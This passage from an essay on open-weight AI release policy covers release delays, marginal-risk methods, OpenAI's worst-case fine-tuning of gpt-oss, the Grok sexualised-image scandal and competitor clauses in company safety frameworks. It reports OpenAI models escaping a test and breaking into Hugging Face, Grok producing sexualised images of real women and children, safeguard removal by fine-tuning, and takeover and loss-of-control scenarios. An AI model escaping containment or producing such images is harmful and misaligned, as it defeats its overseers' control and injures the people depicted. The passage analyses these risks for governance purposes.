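The harm the delay prevented is harder to estimate. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by the claim, but he is nervous about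 it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. At the other extreme, an estimate quoted in *Monday AI Radar 21* put the damage from an open release of Mythos that spring at hundreds of billions of dollars.

GLM-5.3 cannot settle this disagreement, because it was released after almost five months of repairs. A quiet September might mean the capability was less dangerous than people feared, or that the buffer had worked. The low share of open-source patches supports Lambert's view, since it suggests a lot of software was no safer in September than in April. The companies' work on browsers and other widely used products supports the opposing view.

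### The case for resilience first

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal" technology, value delay much less. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium that made nuclear controls at least partly enforceable. Because open models are only months behind closed ones, they think restrictions can cause a delay of a few months at most.

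A government that wanted more time would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable closed ones, and might end up licensing every release. Kapoor and Narayanan object that these restrictions would burden companies and users who have harmed nobody, because of harms that have not yet happened. They also think the restrictions are brittle, because a society that relied on them would lose its protection all at once if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models.

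Kapoor and Narayanan would rather governments invested in resilience, including security testing for schools and hospitals, rewards for people who report flaws, and better screening of DNA orders. They note that automated tools for finding software flaws have far outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit, however, that the transition to a new technology can cause harm. In the early years of the internet, for example, teenagers brought down major shopping sites and search engines.

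They also explain why governments neglect this work. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This explanation fits Aspen Digital's account of 2026.

Withholding models can also hurt defenders. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests, according to Aspen Digital. It used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

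However, Kapoor and Narayanan are arguing about what governments should compel, and a company that chooses to wait two months before publishing a model compels no one else. They accept that some voluntary testing before release could usefully give defenders more time, and that restricting access may help in the short run. Resilience also makes delay more useful. A hospital that can install fixes quickly benefits more from a month's warning than one that cannot, which means a higher *f* in the worked example. If governments took Kapoor and Narayanan's advice, a developer that cut the buffer short would waste more of other people's work.

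### When later risks outweigh the delay

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the harm from open release could be very large, but he doubts that people worried about an AI takeover should campaign against it. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt guesses that releasing their weights would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability.

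Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a huge disaster. Greenblatt puts the deaths from Covid at about 30 million, and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching his total would take about three times that increase, or deadlier pandemics. He calls the estimate quite uncertain. He values the loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open release are that large.

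A larger risk later on is the deciding factor for him. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and thinks open-weight models reduce it because outside researchers can study and alter them and the public sees what AI can do. Even a small reduction would be enough, because he expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people, averaged over the possible outcomes, or about 1.6 billion out of eight billion. Preventing one in 16,000 of those deaths would offset 100,000 deaths.

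The same arithmetic makes Greenblatt's conclusion fragile, since an equally small increase in the later risk would double the harm from release. He concedes that open weights could also help outsiders advance AI in general, which he thinks is probably bad. One commenter objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If that is right, a developer could provide much of the research benefit by publishing a small model and holding back the large one, at least until small models become dangerous too.

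Greenblatt does not campaign for release either. He calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and says that a company releasing such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He expects open release to become harmful once models can substantially speed up AI or bioweapons research, or can survive and copy themselves without human help.

On his figures, each month of release leads to about 8,300 expected deaths. He also thinks much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability, so releasing a model after such screening is in place could be much safer than releasing it before. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the White House issued its screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. Suppliers will have to check their customers and screen every order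 of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, but only federally funded buyers have to use such suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Until then, the buffer is passing without one of the defences that Toner and Greenblatt both recommend, and privately funded buyers will not be covered even afterwards.

### What this asks of a developer

If the buffer is the main protection, a developer that shortens it harms the people whom the defences would have protected a few weeks or months later. The certainty of eventual release does not excuse that harm. A developer can end the buffer early by publishing too soon or letting someone steal the weights. It can also delay the buffer's start by skipping its tests or keeping the results to itself, because then nobody else knows there is anything to prepare for.

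Z.ai announced GLM-5.3's hacking ability in August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Maintainers took about two weeks, on average, to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos. The delay could therefore help a programmer who already had a report of a flaw, but not a hospital that needed to replace its old systems. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the controls in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests.

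If defenders cannot use the extra months, as Kapoor and Narayanan fear, shortening the buffer does less harm, and a developer may do more good by helping them than by waiting. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that hospitals and water utilities need not only access to a powerful model but also tools that fit their systems and engineers to install them. It compares restricted access with China's lockdowns, which kept Covid out for two years. When the lockdowns ended, a wave of deaths followed because too few elderly people had been vaccinated and the vaccines were weaker than Western ones.

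Greenblatt, who argues for tolerating release, also says it would be unacceptable for a company not to test properly for biological risks. He wants companies to remove virology data from the training of these models, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and to argue publicly for DNA screening. A company that skipped the filtering could not defend that choice by citing the benefits he hopes for, since researchers studying how to control AI could learn much the same from a model that knew less about viruses.

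## Marginal risk: how much one release adds

A developer that publishes a dangerous model a few months early does some harm. The second premise of the inevitability argument is that this harm is small compared with what would have happened anyway. Testing that premise requires distinguishing marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds compared with a stated baseline, from absolute risk, which is the total risk people face after the release. For example, someone who throws a lit match into a burning house adds almost no risk, even though the absolute risk is enormous.

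### One release, four baselines

Suppose a novice using a newly published model has a 24 per cent chance (an invented figure) of completing some dangerous task. The model's contribution to that chance depends on what the novice would have used instead.

| What the novice would have used instead | Chance of success | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks, with no AI and no internet | 2% | 22 points |
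| Web search | 8% | 16 points |
| The best open models of a year ago | 15% | 9 points |
| The best open models available now | 22% | 2 points |

A critic can truthfully say that the novice is 22 points more dangerous than before computers could help, and the developer can truthfully say that its model added two points. The last row is the closest match to the second premise because it compares the world with this release to the world without it. But the two-point difference lasts only until a rival would have published an equally good model.

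Developers usually estimate these chances from test scores, which can mislead in either direction. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time finishes the task 11 per cent of the time. At 85 per cent a step, it finishes 20 per cent of the time, so a five-point improvement nearly doubles its successes. But if the attacker's real obstacle is getting equipment, a much better score might change nothing.

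### Six steps for measuring what openness adds

The idea of marginal risk entered this debate largely through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Its 25 authors include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue for resilience over restriction.

In a post accompanying the paper, Kapoor and colleagues give an example of the sort of mistake they wanted to prevent. In October 2023, researchers at MIT reported that open language models could help a malicious user find information about making pandemic pathogens, and recommended that developers stop spreading model weights. They had not checked how much of that information was also on the internet. OpenAI and the research institute RAND each ran a study that made this comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only a web browser.

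Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their method from computer security. It has six steps, which scam emails can illustrate:

1. Identify the threat. The assessor says who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. A lone fraudster and a state intelligence agency need separate analyses.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Criminals were writing personalised scam emails long before they had AI to help.
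3. Describe the existing defences. Email providers filter suspicious messages, and operating systems warn people about dangerous downloads.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If a filter catches a scam email equally well whoever wrote it, a model that writes such emails adds little.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new. They may be able to improve the filters, perhaps with the help of the same models.
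6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve and whether criminals will adapt.

The baseline in the fourth step can also be the same model offered through a closed service, but the assessor must then check how well that service's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse commonly associated with open models, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The study of scam emails did not examine whether AI-written messages could get past existing filters. The disinformation study showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but writing may be a small part of the cost of a campaign that also has to run fake accounts and avoid moderators. The study of cyberattacks offered no evidence that open models had contributed to any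 real incident. The MIT study lacked a comparison with the internet. Only the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered every step. It found that less than 1 per cent of the abuse material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models.

Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but does not show on its own that open models add risk. A developer making the inevitability argument might mistake the lack of proof that open models add much risk for proof that they add little. The RAND and OpenAI studies don't prove that either, because finding no significant difference does not show that there is none, and both tested models that are now very old. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating its own ChatGPT Agent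 as capable of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two threats themselves. For software that automatically finds security flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, because attackers already had good tools and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models this way for harm. One of their stated assumptions was that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. They also warned that evidence of minimal added risk might not last. In 2026, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Their assumption about attack and defence now looks doubtful, and the low estimate from 2024 cannot justify a release today.

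For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. People had long been able to fake such images in Photoshop, but open models made it much easier for people with no skill, and users could adapt the models to depict a particular person.

The method's creators acknowledge that it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release and cannot detect a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of. So a developer that completes all six steps has an estimate of the added risk, but still has to decide whether to release the model.

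### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI made an unusually thorough comparison before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Other publishers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, which is a poor measure of risk when anyone can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could.

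They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, which did not reduce its general ability. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges. They kept the altered models private.

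OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company wanted to answer. The first, about absolute risk, was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means being able to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The second, about marginal risk, was whether publishing the weights would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

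For comparison, the researchers chose three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. In biology, they tested a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking a closed service.

The altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 in biology. On OpenAI's four tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge (practical know-how that scientists rarely write down) and lower on the other three. On four more tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's model.

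The comparison with open models was less clear-cut. The altered gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. Allowing for random error, it was no better than any of the three open models at writing long answers about biological threats, but it was clearly better than them at troubleshooting experiments. In a fairer comparison, where the researchers used gpt-oss as released and without a browser, at least one other open model scored at or near its level on most tests.

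In cybersecurity, the extra training helped very little. On hacking problems of professional difficulty, the altered model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, and no model completed an attack without hints. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional problem to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts would be feasible for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

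Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High in either field. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The study is cautious in one respect, because the researchers did not apply their harmful training to the rival open models. They probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become, which made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. But they may also have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could be, because they had limited training data, gave the model fairly simple tools, and did not try putting back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

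A small difference between models is also no measure of how dangerous they all are. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the best models on the test of tacit knowledge, both open and closed, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If every available model is nearly as good as an expert, releasing another adds little risk, but the models as a group may still be dangerous.

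### The developer as its own judge

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel accept that OpenAI's approach "may seem sensible", but they object that it depends on "a moving target" and on the company's internal rules, without outside oversight.

Each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. OpenAI had to justify releasing gpt-oss in early August 2025, but a few weeks later other developers could compare their own models with it. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Either company could have pointed out that its model was not much better than gpt-oss, and so relied on OpenAI's testing instead of its own. But OpenAI had tested a different model, and two models with similar general scores may differ a great deal in the information about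 viruses they can provide, or in how easily someone can alter them.

A company that publishes one model carelessly can also raise the baseline for its next, which it can then describe as only slightly more dangerous than what is already available. The comparison may be accurate, but it is a poor defence because the company itself made those capabilities available. Comparing a release with existing models can help to excuse a developer only if the developer was not responsible for those models.

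OpenAI chose the rival models, the tests and the point at which a difference counted as significant. Nobody outside the company decided that "a small amount" of new biological capability was acceptable. The charge that it lacked outside oversight is fair, although SecureBio took part in the testing and the research organisation METR was among those that gave feedback. OpenAI also published its methods and their weaknesses so that others could dispute its conclusion. Özcan and colleagues credit DeepSeek and Alibaba with less disclosure.

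Thinking Machines also measured its 2026 release against existing open models, and some companies' safety policies let them consider what competitors have released. Each company still chooses its own comparison. Shared baselines would make self-serving comparisons harder, though, as Zhang says, such baselines are often difficult to establish.

### How small increases add up

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large increase in total risk, even if each looks acceptable by itself. This can happen even if every developer measures its marginal risk honestly.

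Suppose that misuse of open models causes 100 units of expected harm a year, and that ten developers publish models one after another, each raising the current total by 10 per cent. The first release raises the total to 110, the second to 121, and the tenth to about 259 (100 × 1.1¹⁰). Every developer can truthfully report that it added only 10 per cent, but together they have increased expected harm about 2.6-fold. Each release also adds more harm than the one before, from 10 units for the first to nearly 24 for the tenth.

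A rule about marginal risk would not prevent this. If a regulator allowed any release that added less than 15 per cent, and each developer compared its model with those already available, all ten releases would pass. If developers had to compare their models with the original 100 units instead, the second release would fail, because it would bring the total to 21 per cent above that baseline.

The second developer might reasonably call this unfair, since its model added the same percentage as the first. A fixed limit on absolute risk has the same drawback. If the limit were 200 units, the first seven releases would be allowed and the eighth would not, although the eighth developer had behaved no worse than the others. But the alternative puts no limit on total risk, as long as each release adds a small enough amount. The eighth developer also knows how much risk has already built up, which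 the first did not.

Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem in their method. They advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, in case a series of releases gradually pushes open models to a dangerous level. OpenAI's first question, whether gpt-oss could reach High, was a check of absolute risk. A model that reached High would have been a serious concern even if a rival had already published an equally capable one.

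The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI, recommends that developers periodically review whether accumulated capability gains have changed the point at which they should stop releasing models. It also argues that developers should stop at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone can alter an open model and its developer cannot monitor it. OpenAI, by contrast, used the same definition of High for gpt-oss as for its closed models.

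Risk does not have to accumulate. If defenders reduced it by 5 per cent after each of the ten releases, the total would rise by about 55 per cent instead of 159 per cent, and if they reduced it by 9 per cent, it would hardly rise at all. A release that duplicates an existing model may also add no risk. The compounding example assumes that each model is a little more capable than the last and that defenders do not keep up. The slow patching of open-source software in 2026 suggests that this is a realistic worry, at least in hacking.

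### Grok and tools that already existed

People often put the marginal-risk argument more simply by saying that the tools already existed. In January 2026 this was true of software for making sexualised images of real people. Before Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Users soon got around Stable Diffusion's filters, and pornography resembling real people spread across the internet. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that many prominent image models would run on an iPhone or a MacBook.

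Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users could ask Grok's X account to alter a photograph that somebody else had posted, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

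*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine. The reporters used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million showed women in a sexualised way.

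The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a higher figure. It classed about 65 per cent of a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from an 11-day period as sexualised, which implies roughly three million sexualised images in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000. Because that estimate is based on so few images, the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000 through random error alone.

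The group's broad definition of a sexualised image included people in swimwear and did not depend on whether the people shown were real or had consented, so three million is not a count of victims. Musk had also sued the group in 2023 over its research on hate speech. But the Times, working separately, arrived at a number of the same order of magnitude. So did AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), which analysed another 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of them.

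Nothing earlier had worked on this scale. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives an average rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, and at that rate Grok passed 43,000 in under four hours. The comparison exaggerates the difference because a video takes more work than a still picture, but the forum took years to build its collection.

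Ease of use accounts for part of this. Someone using an open-weight model had to find it, install it, perhaps adapt it to a particular person, and have a computer that could run it, while someone using X only had to type a sentence. Many people who would never have set up an open-weight model were evidently willing to use X.

Wider reach also made each image more harmful. A man who makes a fake picture on his own laptop may never show it to anyone, and if he does, he has to find an audience. Grok posted its pictures on the network where women had shared the original photographs and where their friends and colleagues might see them. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote under a sexualised image of herself. Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) describes how this kind of abuse moved from fringe parts of the internet to a mainstream platform.

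X's response is further evidence that convenience mattered. On 8 January it limited Grok's image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. About a week later, X said that it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. After that, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Having to subscribe put many people off, even though it wouldn't stop a determined user. Some of them may have gone elsewhere, including to Grok's own app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still generate sexual content in private, so the drop on X may overstate the total drop.

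Other tools would have produced some of the images if Grok had refused. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X*, for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that the problem goes much further than Grok, and opens with a post inviting readers to see their neighbour without clothes. Nobody knows how many of Grok's users would have turned to other tools. Even if nine out of ten images would have appeared anyway, Grok would still have added 300,000 sexualised images in 11 days on the higher estimate, about 2,300 of them of children.

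Regulators opened investigations quickly but took longer to finish them. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had all begun by the time the Times published its estimate on 22 January. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, was still issuing updates on its investigation in October. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, thinks that existing European law on the risks of large platforms should have helped to prevent the scandal, and sees the European Commission's investigation as a test of whether that law works. The EU's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect at the start of December, the week she wrote.

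A comparison of capabilities, like the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss, would have found little new in Grok, because open models could already make such pictures. Wallace and colleagues concede that they judged marginal risk only by test scores and that other factors, such as how easy a model is to run or adapt, could matter too. Publishing weights does not by itself give a model an audience of millions, so a developer of open models will rarely add the reach that X added. But other companies can put the model into a free app within days, so a developer estimating what its release will add has to consider how people will get hold of the model as well as what it can do.

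## When a competitor's carelessness becomes the baseline

OpenAI and Thinking Machines compared their models with rivals' to decide whether to publish them. Several leading companies have gone further and made the inevitability argument company policy by reserving the right to weaken their own safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research group, examined these clauses in companies' safety frameworks. These documents state which capabilities a company would treat as dangerous and what it would do about them. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) said or implied that they would measure their own risk against what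 competitors had released.

### What the companies allowed themselves

As of October 2025, four of the companies had these rules:

| Company | How a rival's model could matter | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to act |
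| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer built or released a highly capable system without comparable ones | Confirm the facts rigorously, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share evidence of this |
| Google DeepMind | It might relax security for a model if public models with weaker security were about as capable | None in the clause |
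| Meta | It would treat a model as "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model | None in the clause |

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a much narrower exception. The company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. The broader clause in the table dates from October 2024. The other five companies introduced theirs between February and April 2025. In February, Google DeepMind also said that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that statement in September.

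OpenAI set itself the most demanding conditions. But its promise to stay more protective than a rival is easy to keep when the rival has published its weights, because a company could claim to be more protective just by running a closed service with a single weak filter.

Google DeepMind's clause is easier to defend, because it concerns security. A thief gains nothing by stealing a model that is no better than one anyone can download for free. Williams and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let a company compare its model with open ones when deciding how well to protect its weights. They find it less clear whether the code allows this for safeguards against harmful use.

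Meta's definition has an odd consequence if we read it literally. Suppose Meta and a rival each had a model that could help a terrorist carry out the same attack. Meta's model would not be critical, because the terrorist could use the rival's instead. If the rival used the same definition, its model would not be critical either, even though both models could help cause a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

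Microsoft and Amazon said less. Microsoft would consider what a model adds beyond existing tools, including current open-weight models, and Amazon would compare its models with public research and tools such as internet search.

### The companies' reasoning

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained themselves in any detail. Anthropic said that if a rival had already passed a threshold without proper safeguards, the extra risk from Anthropic lowering its own safeguards would be "small". OpenAI said that such a rival would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve.

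Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable. Safeguards cost money and take time, and a company may wonder why it should pay for precautions that don't make anyone much safer. None of the frameworks mentions the fear of losing business to a less careful competitor, but Williams and colleagues suspect that it plays a part. They add that caution can also help a company, since a reputation for safety may attract customers and staff.

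Other industries compare risks too, but usually to keep safety standards high. One European transport principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has killed more passengers. The nearest precedent they mention is in biology, where people sometimes argue that one more laboratory studying a virus adds little risk if several already do. But those laboratories work under strict supervision, and AI companies mostly don't.

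### When matching a rival adds no risk

A company that wants to use such a clause honestly has to establish that its rival's model has the dangerous capability and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies have trouble determining whether even their own models have such a capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having settled whether the model needed them. A rival's public test results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and the rival may keep some of its safeguards secret. The company also has a commercial reason to conclude that the rival's model is dangerous and badly guarded.

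These problems are smaller when the rival's model is open-weight, because anyone can download it and test how easily its refusals can be removed. The clauses then rest on better evidence than when the careless competitor is another closed company.

The company must then show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. For misuse, Williams and colleagues argue that this is true only if people who want to do harm know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.

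They consider the first two conditions questionable. A would-be attacker may not have heard of the weaker model, or may not know what it can do, and may use the most famous chatbot instead. Grok showed how much that kind of convenience can matter. Switching is often easy, but moving from a closed service to an open-weight model can require hardware and skill. In an invented example, suppose 100 people would ask a popular closed model for help with an attack, and 40 of them know of a weaker rival and could use it. If the popular model's developer drops its safeguards, it gives help to 60 people who would otherwise have had none.

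Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold. Models have different strengths, so an attacker who can use two of them freely may be able to do something they couldn't do with either one alone.

The three conditions are most plausible for skilled attackers, who follow new releases and can run any model they like, and least plausible for amateurs, whom refusals and filters are best at stopping. A company that lowers its safeguards because experts can get around them anyway may therefore do most of its damage by helping amateurs.

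The harm from accidents depends less on what the rival does. Chatbots sometimes give dangerous health advice, assist suicide attempts or worsen delusions, and the number of people harmed grows with the number of users. Imagine that a careless rival has 10 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people. If a company with 200 million users lowers its safeguards to the same level, it will harm 2,000 people in addition to the rival's 100. The total would stay the same only if the company's new users all came from services that were just as careless.

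The argument is weaker still for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. Williams and colleagues consider a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing such an event, and say that a second model like it could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither model causes a disaster is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is 1.99 per cent. The second company has added 0.99 percentage points, which means the first company's recklessness barely reduces the risk the second one adds.

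The risks may not be independent. If both companies use the same training methods and those methods have a hidden fault, the models will tend to fail together, and the total risk will be closer to 1 per cent. But Williams and colleagues worry that escaped systems might exchange code or strategies and become harder to control than either would be alone, which could raise the total above 1.99 per cent.

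### How one defector can lower everyone's standards

Even if every company did this arithmetic perfectly, the clauses could still lower standards. When companies measure themselves against competitors, the least responsible one sets the baseline for the rest. Williams and colleagues describe how this can happen suddenly, when one company abandons a safeguard and the others follow to avoid a disadvantage, or gradually, as small increases in risk accumulate unnoticed.

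OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival specifically to avoid such a race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a careless competitor's block 20 per cent. If that promise were the only limit, OpenAI could go down to 21 per cent but not to 19, and so could a third company with the same rule. The race would stop just above the careless competitor's level, but two companies that had been blocking nearly all dangerous requests would now be blocking about a fifth. Anthropic's clause from the same period set no such minimum.

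OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, would forbid most of this if the company applied it strictly, but OpenAI would decide what counted as meaningful. Public acknowledgement helps because outsiders can at least object. Every other company with a similar clause would also learn from it that the baseline has moved.

### Krueger's objection and a reply

David Krueger, who teaches at the Université de Montréal, objected in 2026 to judging catastrophic risks this way at all. He asks us to imagine a laboratory working on dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each month. Its managers then learn that another laboratory is equally careless. Krueger thinks this obviously doesn't make their own conduct acceptable. The arithmetic supports him, since one such laboratory has about an 11 per cent chance of starting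 a pandemic within a year, and two have about a 21 per cent chance between them.

Krueger also doubts that the added risk is small. He counts between three and ten frontier developers, so a simple estimate makes each responsible for between a third and a tenth of the total. If the total is a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, a tenth of that is a 1 per cent chance, which hardly anyone would accept from a company in another industry. He adds that a company can make any increase look small by taking it in smaller steps. His larger complaint is that the companies ought to be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and that comparing themselves with one another makes such risks seem normal.

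One commenter replied that dividing the total by the number of developers can greatly overstate what each one adds, because catastrophe may be overdetermined, meaning several causes would each be enough to produce it. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80 per cent chance of building a superintelligent system capable of killing everyone, and only a 10 per cent chance of having made it safe by then. Everyone's fate depends on the first system to reach that level, because a safe one would prevent dangerous ones from arising later.

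A single developer has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, and the first system is unsafe nine times out of ten, so the chance of catastrophe is 72 per cent. With two developers, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 86.4 per cent. With three, the figures are 99.2 per cent and 89.28 per cent. The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total risk.

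The commenter called the scenario terrible and did not mean this as a defence of the companies. They admitted that the example was oversimplified and ignored both possible coordination and the greater chance that somebody will defect when more parties are involved. Krueger accepted that his estimate had been too simple, but pointed out that it works better when the risks are small, as the 1 per cent example confirms. In that example, a third independent developer would raise the total from 1.99 to 2.97 per cent, contributing almost a third of the new total. He also noted that developers use similar technology, so their risks are correlated, which also reduces what each one adds.

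The reply is arithmetically correct but a poor excuse. Any of the three developers can say that it adds only 2.88 points, given the other two. Those three contributions total 8.64 points, so by this count nobody caused the remaining risk of more than 80 points. Each developer's share looks small only because the other two have already made disaster very likely.

Another commenter objected that people who build advanced AI all do so because they think their presence improves the odds, not because they think they add little risk. Krueger answered that he was criticising institutions' use of marginal risk, not anyone's personal motives. But the objection shows what is at stake when a careful company lowers its standards. Suppose a third developer, with a 50 per cent chance of making its system safe, joins the two careless ones from the example. If all three are equally likely to build advanced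 AI first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 86.4 to about 76 per cent. If the third company then relaxes to its rivals' level, the chance rises to 89.28 per cent.

In the same example, one more careless developer adds about 3 points, while a careful developer that stops being careful adds about 13. The competitor clauses concern the second case. A company that justifies its existence by being safer than its competitors loses that justification if it uses their carelessness as a reason to match them.

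### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised more than any other company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The May 2025 edition still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that has no such unilateral commitment.

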